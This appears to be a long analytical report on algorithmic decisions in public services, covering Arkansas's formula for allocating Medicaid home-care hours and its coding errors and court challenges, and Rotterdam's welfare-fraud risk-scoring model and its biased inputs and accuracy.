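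A group has no hours of its own until somebody attaches them. James, Fries and colleagues (2015), in *Design Principles for HCBS Case Mix*, a guide to using case mix in home- and community-based services, set out the usual arithmetic. Each group has a weight, which expresses how much care its members use compared with other people. The allowance is then:

*hours for the group = average hours per person × (group's weight ÷ average weight of everyone in the programme)*

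If people receive 3.2 hours a day on average and the average weight is 1.1, each person in a group with a weight of 2.5 gets 3.2 × 2.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 7.3 hours a day.

An imaginary woman with cerebral palsy has no therapy, breathing equipment or pressure sores. Her diagnosis makes her Clinically Complex. She needs extensive help to move in bed (4 points), limited help to transfer and to use the toilet (3 points each), and no help to eat (1 point), so her index is 11. The table shows her weekly hours and the effect of changing one thing in her record. The weights come from the Michigan study, where the average weight is 1. The points for each answer, the programme average of 20 hours a week and the resulting hours are illustrative.

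| What the record shows | Category | Index | Weight | Weekly hours (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Clinically Complex | 11 | 2.60 | 52 |
| Help with moving in bed is "limited", not "extensive" | Clinically Complex | 10 | 1.17 | 23 |
| She also has a deep pressure sore | Special Care | 11 | 1.37 | 27 |
| The software overlooks her cerebral palsy | Reduced Physical Functions | 11 | 2.04 | 41 |

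A single point on one activity cuts her care by 29 hours, because the cut-off between two groups lies between 10 and 11. A point on most other answers would have made no difference. The effect in Arkansas was probably less extreme for most people, but Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the challenge, said that some lost dozens of hours a month if they scored 3 instead of 4 on any of a handful of questions. On the assessment's scale, 3 usually stands for limited assistance and 4 for extensive assistance.

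The pressure sore has an odder effect, because it worsens her condition but reduces her allowance. It moves her into a higher-ranked category, but her new group also contains much less dependent people, whose lower use of care pulls down the average. De Liban said things like this happened in Arkansas, and gave pneumonia as an example. Fries denied it and said the formula took account of such changes. The Michigan weights show that it can happen in principle, though the two groups involved had only 15 and 18 members. Bjorkgren and colleagues warned that their samples were too small to give stable weights for every group. A state could also remove the anomaly when it sets the hours.

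No one can check whether Arkansas did so. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department itself decided how many hours each group would get and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

### What was left to the nurse

From January 2016, the nurse still visited, asked the questions and typed the answers into a computer. Much of this required judgement. Two careful nurses could disagree about whether a man who can lift his hips but not roll over needs "limited" or "extensive" help. De Liban said the same people received wildly different scores at different assessments although their condition had not changed. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens.

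Some of the answers assessors recorded were wrong. The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) describes an assessor who recorded that a double amputee had no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. Legal Aid warned clients that nurses sometimes rushed the assessment or made people look more capable than they were. It advised them to have a relative present, ask what the possible scores were, and keep a written record of falls and hospital visits.

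The nurse therefore still had a lot of influence over the hours, but she could not use it deliberately. Only 60 to 70 of the 280-odd questions affected the group, and Legal Aid reports that nurses did not know how the formula worked. A nurse who thought a client needed 50 hours could no longer write down that number and defend it, as she could under the old system, and she had no way of knowing which answers would produce it, short of exaggerating all of them.

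James and colleagues acknowledge a reason to keep the formula from assessors, which is that anyone who knows its exact logic also knows which small changes to an assessment will produce a bigger allowance, and sympathetic assessors may see little harm in making them. James and colleagues still concluded that states could not withhold the formula from people who asked for it, and recommended publishing clear descriptions with diagrams. In Arkansas, clients and their lawyers learned that there was a formula only after they had sued.

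Nurses could neither change the result nor explain it. In 2016 an assessor went through the questions with Dobbs, consulted a laptop and told her that her hours would fall. Dobbs told The Guardian that when she protested that she could not manage, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me." De Liban heard much the same from other clients' nurses, who said it was the computer, not them. These are the recollections of a woman who lost hours and of her side's lawyer, so they may make the nurses sound more abrupt than they were. But a nurse probably could not truthfully have said much else, because she knew the client's answers and the number of hours but not how one led to the other.

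Craig Cloud, who directed the division in charge of ARChoices, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the formula, could not explain it, and knew of nobody in the department who could. This account of the testimony is from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the opposing side in the litigation, which describes the formula as 16 pages long. The testimony is surprising because the department had evidently had some earlier contact with the method's inventors. The Michigan guide to case mix was produced with federal money that came through a subcontract with Arkansas, and it thanks two Arkansas representatives for helping to guide the project.

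After the visit, the department wrote a plan of care with the assigned hours and posted it to the client with an 18-page report of the assessment. The client could check the report for wrong answers but could not tell from it which ones mattered. If she appealed within 10 days, she kept her old hours until the hearing, but she would owe the department for the extra care if she lost. De Liban counted 196 appeals at one point, of which nine succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds and with Legal Aid's help.

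The nurse could see the client, which was the condition for real review that Indiana's officials most often lacked. But she had no authority over the hours and did not understand the formula. In one sense "nominal review" overstates her role, because the department never asked her to review the result. She supplied the data and told the client the outcome. Still, she was the only official the client met before the decision, so it was natural for Dobbs to argue with her.

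### Who lost hours

The formula cut Dobbs's care from 56 hours a week to 32. She put off baths and trained herself to go to the bathroom only at set times. The formula also cut Ledgerwood's hours substantially. He had fought the department over his care before, and Legal Aid first heard of the change when he called De Liban.

Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, and aides looked after her while her son was at work. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the new system cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Seven others, who sued in state court in January 2017, had been receiving between 40 and 56 hours a week and lost an average of 43 percent of those hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) reports that they had sat in their own waste,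 gone without meals and risked falls.

About 100 people came to Legal Aid over about a year. Most had been receiving 40 hours or more and had lost 20 to 60 percent of them. Legal Aid concluded that the formula probably hurt the most severely disabled people worst. But these people were not a representative sample, because nobody whose hours rose had a reason to call, and someone who lost two hours might not have bothered. The cases show that some people with severe disabilities had large cuts, but not how common those cuts were.

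A department review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. State officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours. The department told the court that it did not regularly keep such statistics, and it gave no figures for the size of the cuts or increases.

The way the department distributed hours among the groups is better evidence for Legal Aid's conclusion, because it does not depend on who chose to call a lawyer. The new maximum was 81 hours a week, far above the old one, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. In November 2016 only 158 people, about 2 percent of the programme, were in the group that received 46 hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2018 that most recipients could get no more than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as depending on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding.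 A person like Dobbs, who needs help with nearly everything but needs no medical equipment, was therefore almost certain to lose hours at her first reassessment.

### The errors with diabetes and cerebral palsy

Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Jacobs. Ledgerwood dropped out when the judge found that he lacked standing, and Jacobs's case went to trial in Helena that October. Fries testified about how the formula worked. De Liban asked him whether he could sort a person's assessment into a category by hand. Fries said he could, given a little time, and worked through Jacobs's answers. He put her in a more severe category than the department's software had. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that there had been a mistake and the department would restore Jacobs's hours.

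The department had hired a vendor, the Center for Information Management, to turn the formula into software, and the vendor had used a version that left out diabetes. Its president, Douglas Zimmer, said that as far as the company knew it was doing this correctly, and New York used the same version. Fries did not call the choice an error either, and described it as a very marginal call. But in a report to the state he found that leaving out diabetes had disadvantaged about 19 percent of all beneficiaries, and that the more widely used version suited Arkansas slightly better.

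The problem with cerebral palsy was an ordinary programming error, and Zimmer accepted that it was the company's. The software mishandled the diagnosis and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. In the worked example, overlooking the diagnosis puts the woman in Reduced Physical Functions instead of Clinically Complex, and she loses 11 hours even though the nurse has recorded everything correctly. The same error would give her more hours under the Michigan study's second set of weights, which covers paid care alone.

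The assessing nurse could not have found either problem. Her screen correctly showed that the client had diabetes or cerebral palsy, and the mistake came after that. To detect it, she would have needed the formula, knowledge of which version the state meant to use, and enough time to do what Fries did in court. She would also have needed a reason to suspect an error, and a large cut was a weak one when nearly half the programme was losing hours.

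A nurse might still have thought that 32 hours could not be right for a woman who cannot use her hands. That was the strongest evidence she had, but it could not show whether the software had an error, because the formula does not estimate what a person needs. James and colleagues state that case mix measures "what is, not what should/could be", and Fries told The Guardian that it divides the available money as fairly as possible, whether or not there is enough. If the budget is small, a formula that works correctly will still give people too few hours, so a nurse visiting a client could not tell a programming error from a tight budget.

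Department staff could probably have caught the errors fairly easily by running a few dozen assessments through a second version of the software or sending them to Fries. James and colleagues had also advised states to keep checking assessments for accuracy and to have a second assessor revisit some clients, though this would have caught wrong answers, not faulty code. The department found the fault in Jacobs's case only because a lawyer asked the formula's inventor to do the calculation in front of a judge.

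The judge, D. P. Marshall, found that the department had not told Jacobs enough about why her hours had changed, and ordered it not to reduce them until it had explained the specific reasons in writing. He did not rule on whether the formula was any good. The department defeated a separate claim that it lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016). It then kept using the formula, but began to send people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. The lists would not have helped anyone with cerebral palsy whose answers were all correct, though they would help a client who could no longer find last year's report.

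When the department learned of the cerebral palsy fault, officials discussed by email what they owed the people affected. Some suggested that those who had not appealed had given up their right to object. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software problem that the department had not noticed. One official eventually argued that the right thing to do was to compensate people for care they had needed and not received. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, TechTonic Justice, which De Liban later founded, credits press coverage with forcing the state to fix errors in the formula. It is unclear whether the state ever began to count diabetes.

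The department restored Dobbs's hours after the federal ruling, then cut them when it brought the formula back with new notices. It quietly restored them again during her appeal, at about the time the cerebral palsy fault came to light, and De Liban suspected the two events were connected.

### The state's case for a formula

Arkansas officials said the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the new assessment was much more objective. According to the department, federal officials also wanted an objective tool, and approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use one to allocate hours. They kept to this position in the 2018 email that ruled out nurse discretion.

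There is a serious argument for using a formula. James and colleagues note that when nurses or care managers set hours individually, the hours can depend on things that have little to do with need. Some give every client a standard package, and some clients get more because they or their families keep asking. Someone who is confused and has no family to speak for her is likely to lose out. A formula gives her the same hours as anyone else with the same answers. It also lets a state that has to save money decide whom to protect. According to the same guide, Louisiana used case mix to reduce its costs without disproportionately affecting people with greater needs.

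Arkansas never showed that its nurses had been unfair, and recipients pointed out that the state had no evidence of bias. The state-wide figures, discussed later, bear on whether the nurses' hours varied more than people's needs did. The Michigan study offers the state only a little support. Adding the agency that arranged a person's care to the formula raised the share of cost variation it explained from 33.7 to 36.7 percent. Differences in agencies' habits therefore accounted for little of the inconsistency, although assessors within an agency may still have differed.

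The same study also gives reason to doubt how well the groups predict care. They explained a third of the variation in paid and unpaid care combined. Unpaid help from families averaged about 30 hours a week, and paid care roughly four. For paid care alone, excluding the rehabilitation groups, they explained 7 percent, which is poor for a programme like ARChoices that allocated paid hours. However, the researchers took these measurements when people first entered the programme, before some of them had any paid care in place, and the results for paid and unpaid care together improved at later assessments. Some of the unexplained variation is also the inconsistency that a formula is supposed to remove. Even so, two people in the same group can need quite different amounts of help, and a nurse who visits both will see the difference.

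A state can use uniform rules and still take account of what a nurse sees. The Michigan guide, which appeared six months before Arkansas switched, describes states where the formula sets a starting point and a care manager can adjust it within limits. It also discusses letting existing clients keep their hours, or reporting the new results for a while before acting on them. It warns that Louisiana, which had not let existing clients keep their hours, had faced many appeals. Fries later said that he recommends protecting existing clients or adjusting their care gradually, and leaving people some room to change the results. He said Arkansas officials had not listened.

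These safeguards cost money, and some would not have helped Dobbs much. The guide gives 5 percent as an example of how far a person's hours might vary from the formula. For Dobbs, who was given 32 hours a week, that is about an hour and a half, and she had lost 24. Maryland had planned a process for reviewing individual requests for more hours, with money set aside to pay for them, which would have been more useful to someone in her position. With such a process, a nurse who thought 32 hours was too few could at least have told Dobbs where to ask for more.

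## Arkansas after the courts stopped the formula

A client who lost hours could appeal, but few appeals succeeded, and a successful one changed only that person's hours. Legal Aid therefore also challenged the formula in court, first over the notices clients received and then over how the department had adopted the rule. No judge ruled on whether the formula gave people the right number of hours.

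### Two lawsuits about notice

The federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, named after Ethel Jacobs and the department's director, began in May 2016. In July, Judge Marshall of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ordered the department not to change Jacobs's hours until he decided the case, but he would not stop the assessments for everyone else. His final order in November required notices that explained in plain terms how the formula and the person's health conditions led to the reduction. Legal Aid announced that more than 7,000 people could rest easier, though the department could still cut their hours once it had explained why. Jacobs died eleven days after Marshall ruled, according to Davis in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

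Bradley Ledgerwood, whom Marshall had dismissed from the federal case, sued again with six others in January 2017, this time in state court in Pulaski County. Arkansas law requires an agency to give 30 days' notice of a new rule, describe it and let the public comment. The department had published a 242-page packet in August 2015. The notice, which the Arkansas Supreme Court reproduced in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), covered the merger of two older programmes and a rise in the personal care rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour, but did not mention the formula. In December 2015, Craig Cloud wrote to clients that they would "continue to receive the same services".

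In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or reducing their care hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld his order in November. The court accepted that money could not make up for missed care, partly on the testimony of Louella Jones, whose hours had fallen from 40 a week to 19.

On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the formula for the whole programme, which then served about 8,800 people, until the department adopted the rule properly, because it had given inadequate notice in 2015. Even a flawless formula would have been barred on those grounds, and the department could reinstate this one without fixing its coding errors if it gave proper notice. Griffen also did not need to weigh the people who had lost hours against those who had gained. According to Legal Aid figures that Davis (2018) reported in *Judge*, for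 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 43 percent of people assessed by May 2016 had gained hours and 47 percent had lost them.

The department reinstated the formula within four days. It used an emergency rule, which an Arkansas agency can adopt without public notice to address an imminent peril to public welfare or to comply with federal law. Officials said Griffen's ruling had created the emergency by leaving them no approved way to award hours. Griffen suspended the rule on 21 May and two days later found the department in contempt of court, calling the situation "a manufactured emergency".

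In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court voted five to two to reverse the contempt finding, holding that the department had adopted the emergency rule properly, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The ruling came too late to make a practical difference. But an emergency rule can last 120 days, so this one could have run until mid-September 2018, about when the department first expected a permanent rule to take effect. If Griffen had let it stand, the state could have kept assessing people, though this would have cut some clients' hours before the public had commented on the formula.

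### Whether nurses could set the hours again

Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid proposed a simpler response to the emergency, which was to let nurses set the hours as they had before 2016. The department replied that this would violate the terms of its federal waiver. According to Davis in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, Griffen noted at the contempt hearing that no official had testified to asking the federal government whether that was true.

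The state then asked the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, and George Failla, a deputy director there, replied by email on 12 June. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he wrote that Arkansas had to assess people by the method in its approved waiver and that CMS had approved no alternative. He added that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

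The rule behind his answer comes from section 1915(c) of the Social Security Act, which governs such waivers. In its application, a state describes whom it will serve, how it will assess them, and what services it will provide. If CMS approves, the state must run the programme as described. Under *42 CFR 441.304* (2016), a new waiver can take effect only on or after the date of approval. To make a substantial change later, the state must apply for an amendment and wait for approval again. The federal government paid about 70 percent of the cost of ARChoices and could withhold the money if Arkansas broke the terms. The department therefore had good reason not to let nurses set the hours again without CMS approval.

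De Liban objected that Failla had been answering a "very short and slanted" letter. He also said that no federal regulation requires an algorithm, as Arkansas's practice before 2016 showed. He was probably right about the regulations, but that did not help in June 2018, because the waiver CMS had approved for Arkansas included the formula.

Failla's statement that CMS would never approve discretion is harder to accept. For years, Arkansas nurses had decided how many hours of care people received, and some of the states in the Michigan guide let a care manager adjust the formula's result. CMS may have come to prefer standard tools, but Arkansas could still have asked for something between a fixed formula and a nurse's unaided judgement.

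The state was already working on other changes to the waiver. Emails reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette show that the state's nursing home association had hired consultants to help with the drafting, and that its director sent officials proposed amendments in March 2018, two months before Griffen's ruling. The resulting plan replaced the formula. The state could not have used the plan in May because it still needed approval, but it shows that the formula was not the only method Arkansas could propose.

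The department's easiest option was to announce the old rule again with proper notice. Griffen had found in February 2017 that the original notice was probably inadequate, and the Supreme Court had agreed that November. If the department had issued a new notice that winter, with 30 days for comments, the May ruling would probably have had little to stop. Instead, the department defended the old notice. After the ruling it planned a permanent rule, but its lawyers dropped the plan because of what Griffen said at the contempt hearing, then asked him on 11 June whether they could start again. By the time Failla wrote, the state had few lawful choices, largely because it had not taken earlier ones.

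### The backlog

On 11 June the department had 870 unprocessed applications, and 1,360 people were due for their annual assessment. New applicants were the most clearly harmed, because they could not start receiving care under the programme. Existing clients whose hours the formula would have cut kept them, but those whose condition had worsened could not be assessed for more. Mark White, a deputy director at the department, did not yet know whether federal officials would let the state keep serving people whose assessments were overdue.

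A new permanent rule took effect on 1 October 2018. Griffen found that the department had adopted it properly and lifted his order that month. The department then used the formula for a final three months. In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal against the May ruling as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). It did not decide how much an agency must tell the public about a formula before adopting one.

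### Minutes per task

On 8 October, a week after the permanent rule took effect, the department published its plan to scrap the formula. The nursing home association, which had promised the governor savings of $250 million over five years, took part in the drafting. AARP, which represents older Americans, complained that nobody else seemed to have been involved. The department said that the consultants gave technical help and that its own staff made every policy decision.

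The new system, in use from January 2019, splits the work between two nurses. A nurse from a contractor, Optum, visits the client and asks questions from a set of more than 300 originally developed in Minnesota. Software uses the answers to place the client in a tier, which determines whether the client qualifies. If so, a nurse from the department draws up a care plan that specifies the hours of care.

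Those hours come from adding up tasks. The Arkansas Department of Human Services calls its method the Task and Hour Standards, and uses it to calculate how much time is reasonable and medically necessary for each activity. The arithmetic is:

*weekly hours = sum of (minutes per task × times per week) ÷ 60*

Suppose a woman needs 45 minutes' help with bathing once a day, 15 minutes with dressing twice a day, 30 minutes with eating three times a day and 10 minutes with the toilet six times a day. These illustrative figures add up to 225 minutes a day, or just over 26 hours a week. If the nurse allows 20 minutes for each meal instead of 30, the woman loses three and a half hours a week. Under the old formula, one changed answer could leave her hours the same or move her into another group and reduce them by far more.

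| Period | Who visits | What sets the hours | What the nurse can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2015 | Department nurse | Her own judgement | The hours, up to a weekly maximum |
| 2016 to 2018, with a break from May to October 2018 | Department nurse | The formula | Her answers to the questions |
| Since January 2019 | Optum nurse for eligibility, department nurse for the care plan | Minutes per task, up to a yearly spending limit | The estimate of help needed, within the state's standards |

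The department's nurse regained part of what she lost in 2016. She can see how the total is calculated, and a client who thinks 20 minutes is too short for a meal can dispute that figure with her. But she still cannot set the total at 50 hours based on her own judgment of what seems right for the client.

She also works under a spending limit. As proposed in 2018, the limit was $30,000 a year for people who needed extensive or total help with all three of moving about, eating and using the toilet, $20,000 for those who needed it with two, and $5,000 for everyone else. At $18 an hour, the state's 2016 rate for personal care, that buys about 32, 21 and 5 hours a week. The limits bring back some of the old formula's sudden drops, because a client who needs help with two of the activities instead of three has a third less to spend. The state let people already receiving more than $30,000 of care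 keep their full amount in 2019 and 95 percent of it in 2020.

The department's nurse has even less influence over eligibility, because the contractor's questions and the software come first. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, which gives the plaintiffs' side, the new system found 30 percent of people ineligible for any care.

### *Elder v. Gillespie*

Ginger Elder of Jonesboro was one of them. The department had increased her care in each of the formula's three years, to about 30 hours a week. After an assessment in January 2019, it decided she no longer qualified. It later withdrew that decision and gave her about 30 hours again, which suggests the assessment was wrong or at least hard to defend.

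By then Elder had gone two months without care. Medicaid rules let a client who appeals in time keep her benefits until the hearing. Elder appealed before the department had sent her formal notice, but it ended her services anyway. She sued in May 2019. Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor later joined the case. Dearmore's care had fallen from 143 hours a month to 103, and Taylor's from 137 to under 87. Dearmore's notice came with the task-and-hour form, but she said it did not identify a reduction or give a reason for one.

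*Elder v. Putnam* (2021), an order from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas in the same case under a later title, describes how the plaintiffs thought this happened. They alleged that the department's computers cut services by the tenth day after a notice unless staff in several offices intervened by hand, which took at least three working days. A client who used most of her ten days to appeal could therefore lose care even if everybody acted immediately. The plaintiffs also alleged that for almost two years nobody in the division running ARChoices was responsible for checking whether appeals had arrived in time. If so, officials had the authority to continue care, but the software cut it before they used that authority.

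The department admitted the interruptions and called them mistakes. Its officials argued that they were immune from paying damages personally. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let the claims go ahead, taking the allegations as true at that stage. They held that clients had a clearly established right to adequate notice. They saw no fundamental difference between the case and *Jacobs*, so Marshall's narrow ruling about letters six years earlier helped expose the officials to personal liability.

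The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations at trial. Albarado's *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials* (2023) reports that the state paid $460,000, with $120,000 going to each plaintiff and $100,000 to Legal Aid. The department also agreed to change its notices and appeal procedures, train staff, and give people longer to appeal without losing care. Legal Aid of Arkansas had warned the department about the problem at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019, according to its *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). Taylor blamed the policy and the people who made it, not necessarily the frontline nurses.

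### The 2025 change to personal care

In November 2025 the department proposed giving nurses a larger part in assessments again, but in a different programme. State Plan Personal Care is an ordinary Medicaid benefit that provides adults with up to 64 hours of help a month. People can receive it without being in ARChoices, so the department does not need a waiver to run it.

*Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (Hill, 2025) proposed that, from 1 April 2026, Optum would stop assessing people who receive only personal care. A registered nurse working for the company that provides the care would assess them instead. The nurse's assessment would be used to calculate the hours the company could request, the client's doctor would prescribe the care, and the department or its contractor would authorise the final amount. The department expected the changes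 to save about $6.2 million a year.

A nurse employed by a care provider has a different conflict of interest from one employed by the state, because the provider earns more when clients receive more hours. Having someone else authorise the hours is a sensible precaution, though that person would be relying on the nurse's form and the doctor's prescription.

None of this gave ARChoices nurses back their old discretion. Hill and Inman (2025), in *Updates from Aging & Adult Services*, told care providers that people in the waiver would continue with "business as usual", meaning that a nurse would authorise the services in the care plan after the Optum assessment. The proposed manual also allows reassessments by telehealth, so the assessor may no longer see how a client gets from the bed to the chair. Hill and Inman acknowledged that ARChoices budgets fell well short of what the state spends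 on people in institutions. They wanted the spending limits, last set in 2021, to match the current cost of institutional care.

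## Rotterdam investigators and the ranked list of recipients

Rotterdam's risk model helped the city decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to call in for a re-examination, a check on whether a benefit still fits a person's circumstances. It did not set benefit amounts, whereas Arkansas's formula set hours of care. The evidence suggests that the officials who carried out the re-examinations reached their own conclusions. But they became involved only after the city had sent the invitation, and no official seems to have checked whether there was a good reason to send it.

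### From old investigations to a ranked list

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, and the city took over development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) says its journalists contacted dozens of cities and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, so Rotterdam's model is unusually well documented but not necessarily worse than the others.

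Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how the last version, from 2020, worked. So does Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article Lighthouse's journalists wrote with the magazine WIRED.

1. The city gathered the labelled records of 12,707 people it had already investigated. About half had a violation.
2. Each record held 315 inputs, from age and district to how often the person had emailed the city.
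3. A program used the records to build a small decision tree of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each answer leads to a different branch, and every branch ends in a number.
4. The program then built a second tree to correct the errors of the first, and continued in this way until it had 500. Programmers call this technique gradient boosting.
5. The city ran every current recipient's data through all the trees and combined the results into a risk score from 0 to 1.
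6. The city ranked recipients by score and called in those at the top, usually 1,000 to 1,500 a year.

The city set the number of invitations in advance and worked down the ranked list, with no fixed score above which a person counted as suspicious. It would therefore have called in about a thousand people even in a year when hardly anyone had broken a rule. People chosen from the list made up at most a third of everyone the city re-examined, according to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). The city chose the rest at random or by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood. SP Rotterdam, the local branch of the Socialist Party, complained that the yearly target of 6,000 re-examinations put figures before people.

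The labels did not separate fraud from honest mistakes. Recipients must report even small changes in their income or household immediately, and many do not understand how. Forgetting to report a change and hiding a job both counted as violations. The score therefore estimated the chance that an official would find something to correct, which is much less sinister than a risk of fraud. In answers to parliament published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021), a minister relayed the city's similar position that the model did not detect fraud but estimated the chance that something was wrong with a benefit.

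Some inputs affected the model's scores far more than others. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) takes the following figures from a letter by Richard Moti, then the alderman for work and income. They measure how heavily the model relied on an input, but not whether that input raised or lowered the score.

| Input | Relative importance | Removed by the city in 2021 |
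|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a Dutch language requirement | 15 | Yes |
| Days exempt from applying for jobs for medical reasons | 14 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11 | No |
| Number of children | 11 | No |
| Being a woman | 10 | Yes |
| Psychological obstacles to work | 7 | Yes |

In its Algorithm Register entry, the city states that the algorithm did not process information such as age or health status. That is wrong for the 2020 version, in which age was by far the most important input.

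### How caseworkers' notes became part of the score

Fifty-four of the 315 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments of such things as how well a person coped with setbacks, whether they could influence others, and whether their clothes and hair suited a job application. Many came from the city's records of its efforts to get recipients back to work. A caseworker who wrote that a client seemed dispirited was probably thinking about what kind of job or training might suit the client.

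The software recorded any remark in the comment fields as a 1 and a blank as a 0, so a note that a client showed a desire to achieve results had the same effect as a note that he showed none. The manual did not tell caseworkers this, or that their notes went into a risk score at all. A Rotterdam caseworker who relied on it therefore had no reason to think she was contributing to an investigation, whereas Arkansas nurses knew that their answers would determine someone's hours, even if they did not know how.

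A blank comment field could also raise someone's score. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the missing comments slightly raised the score for one migrant profile. Perhaps caseworkers found it harder to judge the attitude of people they could barely talk to. Caseworkers' estimates of how soon someone would find work affected the score more. In a simulation in the Pulitzer Center article, a man with some of the characteristics of a recent migrant moved 3,290 places up the list when his caseworker doubted that he would find a job in Rotterdam.

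Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that gives non-binding ethical advice, later listed assertiveness and professional appearance among the inputs that cities should not use for this purpose. Two caseworkers can easily disagree about whether a client is assertive, and neither opinion is much evidence of whether the client has reported his income.

Earlier judgements also entered the model through the choice of whom to investigate. The training data included people chosen at random, through themed checks and by earlier versions of the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also included people who had been reported anonymously. These methods find violations at very different rates. In 2022, for example, the city found violations in 36 percent of fraud investigations that followed a tip or report and in 13.8 percent of re-examinations, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beantwoording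 technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN*, the municipality's answers to a council committee.

Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, but that most of the women in the training data were selected because of a tip and most of the men through a random check. Far more of the women's records would be labeled as violations, and the model would learn that women are riskier. This would look like a finding about women, even though nobody had programmed a prejudice against them. Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether anything like this happened, because the city would not explain in detail how it had selected the people in the data.

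The labels were also human judgements, and some were probably wrong. A man whom the Pulitzer Center article calls Oran received a monthly loan from a relative and documented it as the city asked. Investigators accused him of fraud anyway, and the city withheld €6,000. He cleared his name in June 2021, after three years and two appeals. The city had selected him through a themed check of single men, not through the model. But if his record entered the training data before he won, the data included a compliant man labelled as a rule-breaker.

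van Schie and colleagues trace the inputs further back, to decades of Dutch debate about migrants, single mothers and who deserves support. They argue that anyone who had studied the list of inputs in the light of this history could have foreseen the bias before the city used the model. This is persuasive for an input such as a mother's age at first childbirth, which has no obvious bearing on whether she is entitled to welfare. It is less so for the inputs about partners and housemates. Benefits depend on who lives in a household, and an undeclared partner is one of the city's own examples of real fraud, so a model built without any prejudice would probably use such information too.

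### How many violations the model found

The city's internal evaluation found that the model was 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. When the city did choose at random, it found violations by about 21 percent of people. In 1,000 random interviews, officials would therefore find about 210 violations. In 1,000 interviews with people the model had picked, they would find about

*210 × 1.5 = 315*

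and the other 685 people would turn out to have broken no rule. The model would have had to do nearly two and a half times as well as chance before even half of the people it picked had a violation.

This calculation assumes that the 50 percent applies to ordinary recipients. If the city measured it on the training data, where half the people had a violation, the gain in practice could have been larger or smaller. The starting figure of 21 percent also fell later, to 13.8 percent in 2022, when the city had gone back to random selection. At that rate, the same model would find 207 violations and send 793 compliant people to an interview, so most of the people selected would be compliant at either rate.

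The city took a more favourable view of the model in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), a privacy assessment for a planned successor. The assessment reports that from 2018 to 2021 the model's selections led to more terminated benefits and repayments than random or themed checks did. It concludes that the model predicted well and helped spare compliant people a burdensome investigation.

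The model could spare some compliant people an interview. To find 315 violations by random selection, officials would have to interview 1,500 people, of whom 1,185 would be compliant. With the model, they would interview only 685 compliant people for the same result. But the city fixed the number of re-examinations in advance, so better targeting mostly produced more findings and did not reduce the number of interviews. The compliant people it called in were also those who resembled people with past violations, rather than the cross-section of recipients that random selection would produce.

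Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, reviewed the city's performance graph for Lighthouse Reports and called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the 50 percent is right, since 105 extra violations in 1,000 interviews is more than luck would produce. A high score was still a weak reason to single anyone out. In 2022, officials found violations after 47 percent of reports from colleagues and other agencies. Those cases went to specialist fraud investigators, who may have looked harder, but a concrete report about a person was probably a much better indicator of a violation than her score.

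### Whether investigators followed the score

According to the privacy assessment, the income consultant who carried out a re-examination did not know how the city had selected the person. If the office really worked this way, automation bias towards the score was impossible because the consultant never saw it. However, the assessment dates from January 2023, when the model was already out of use, and it describes the procedure without testing whether staff followed it. A consultant might also have tried to guess how someone was selected, but would often have been wrong because most re-examinations came from the other methods.

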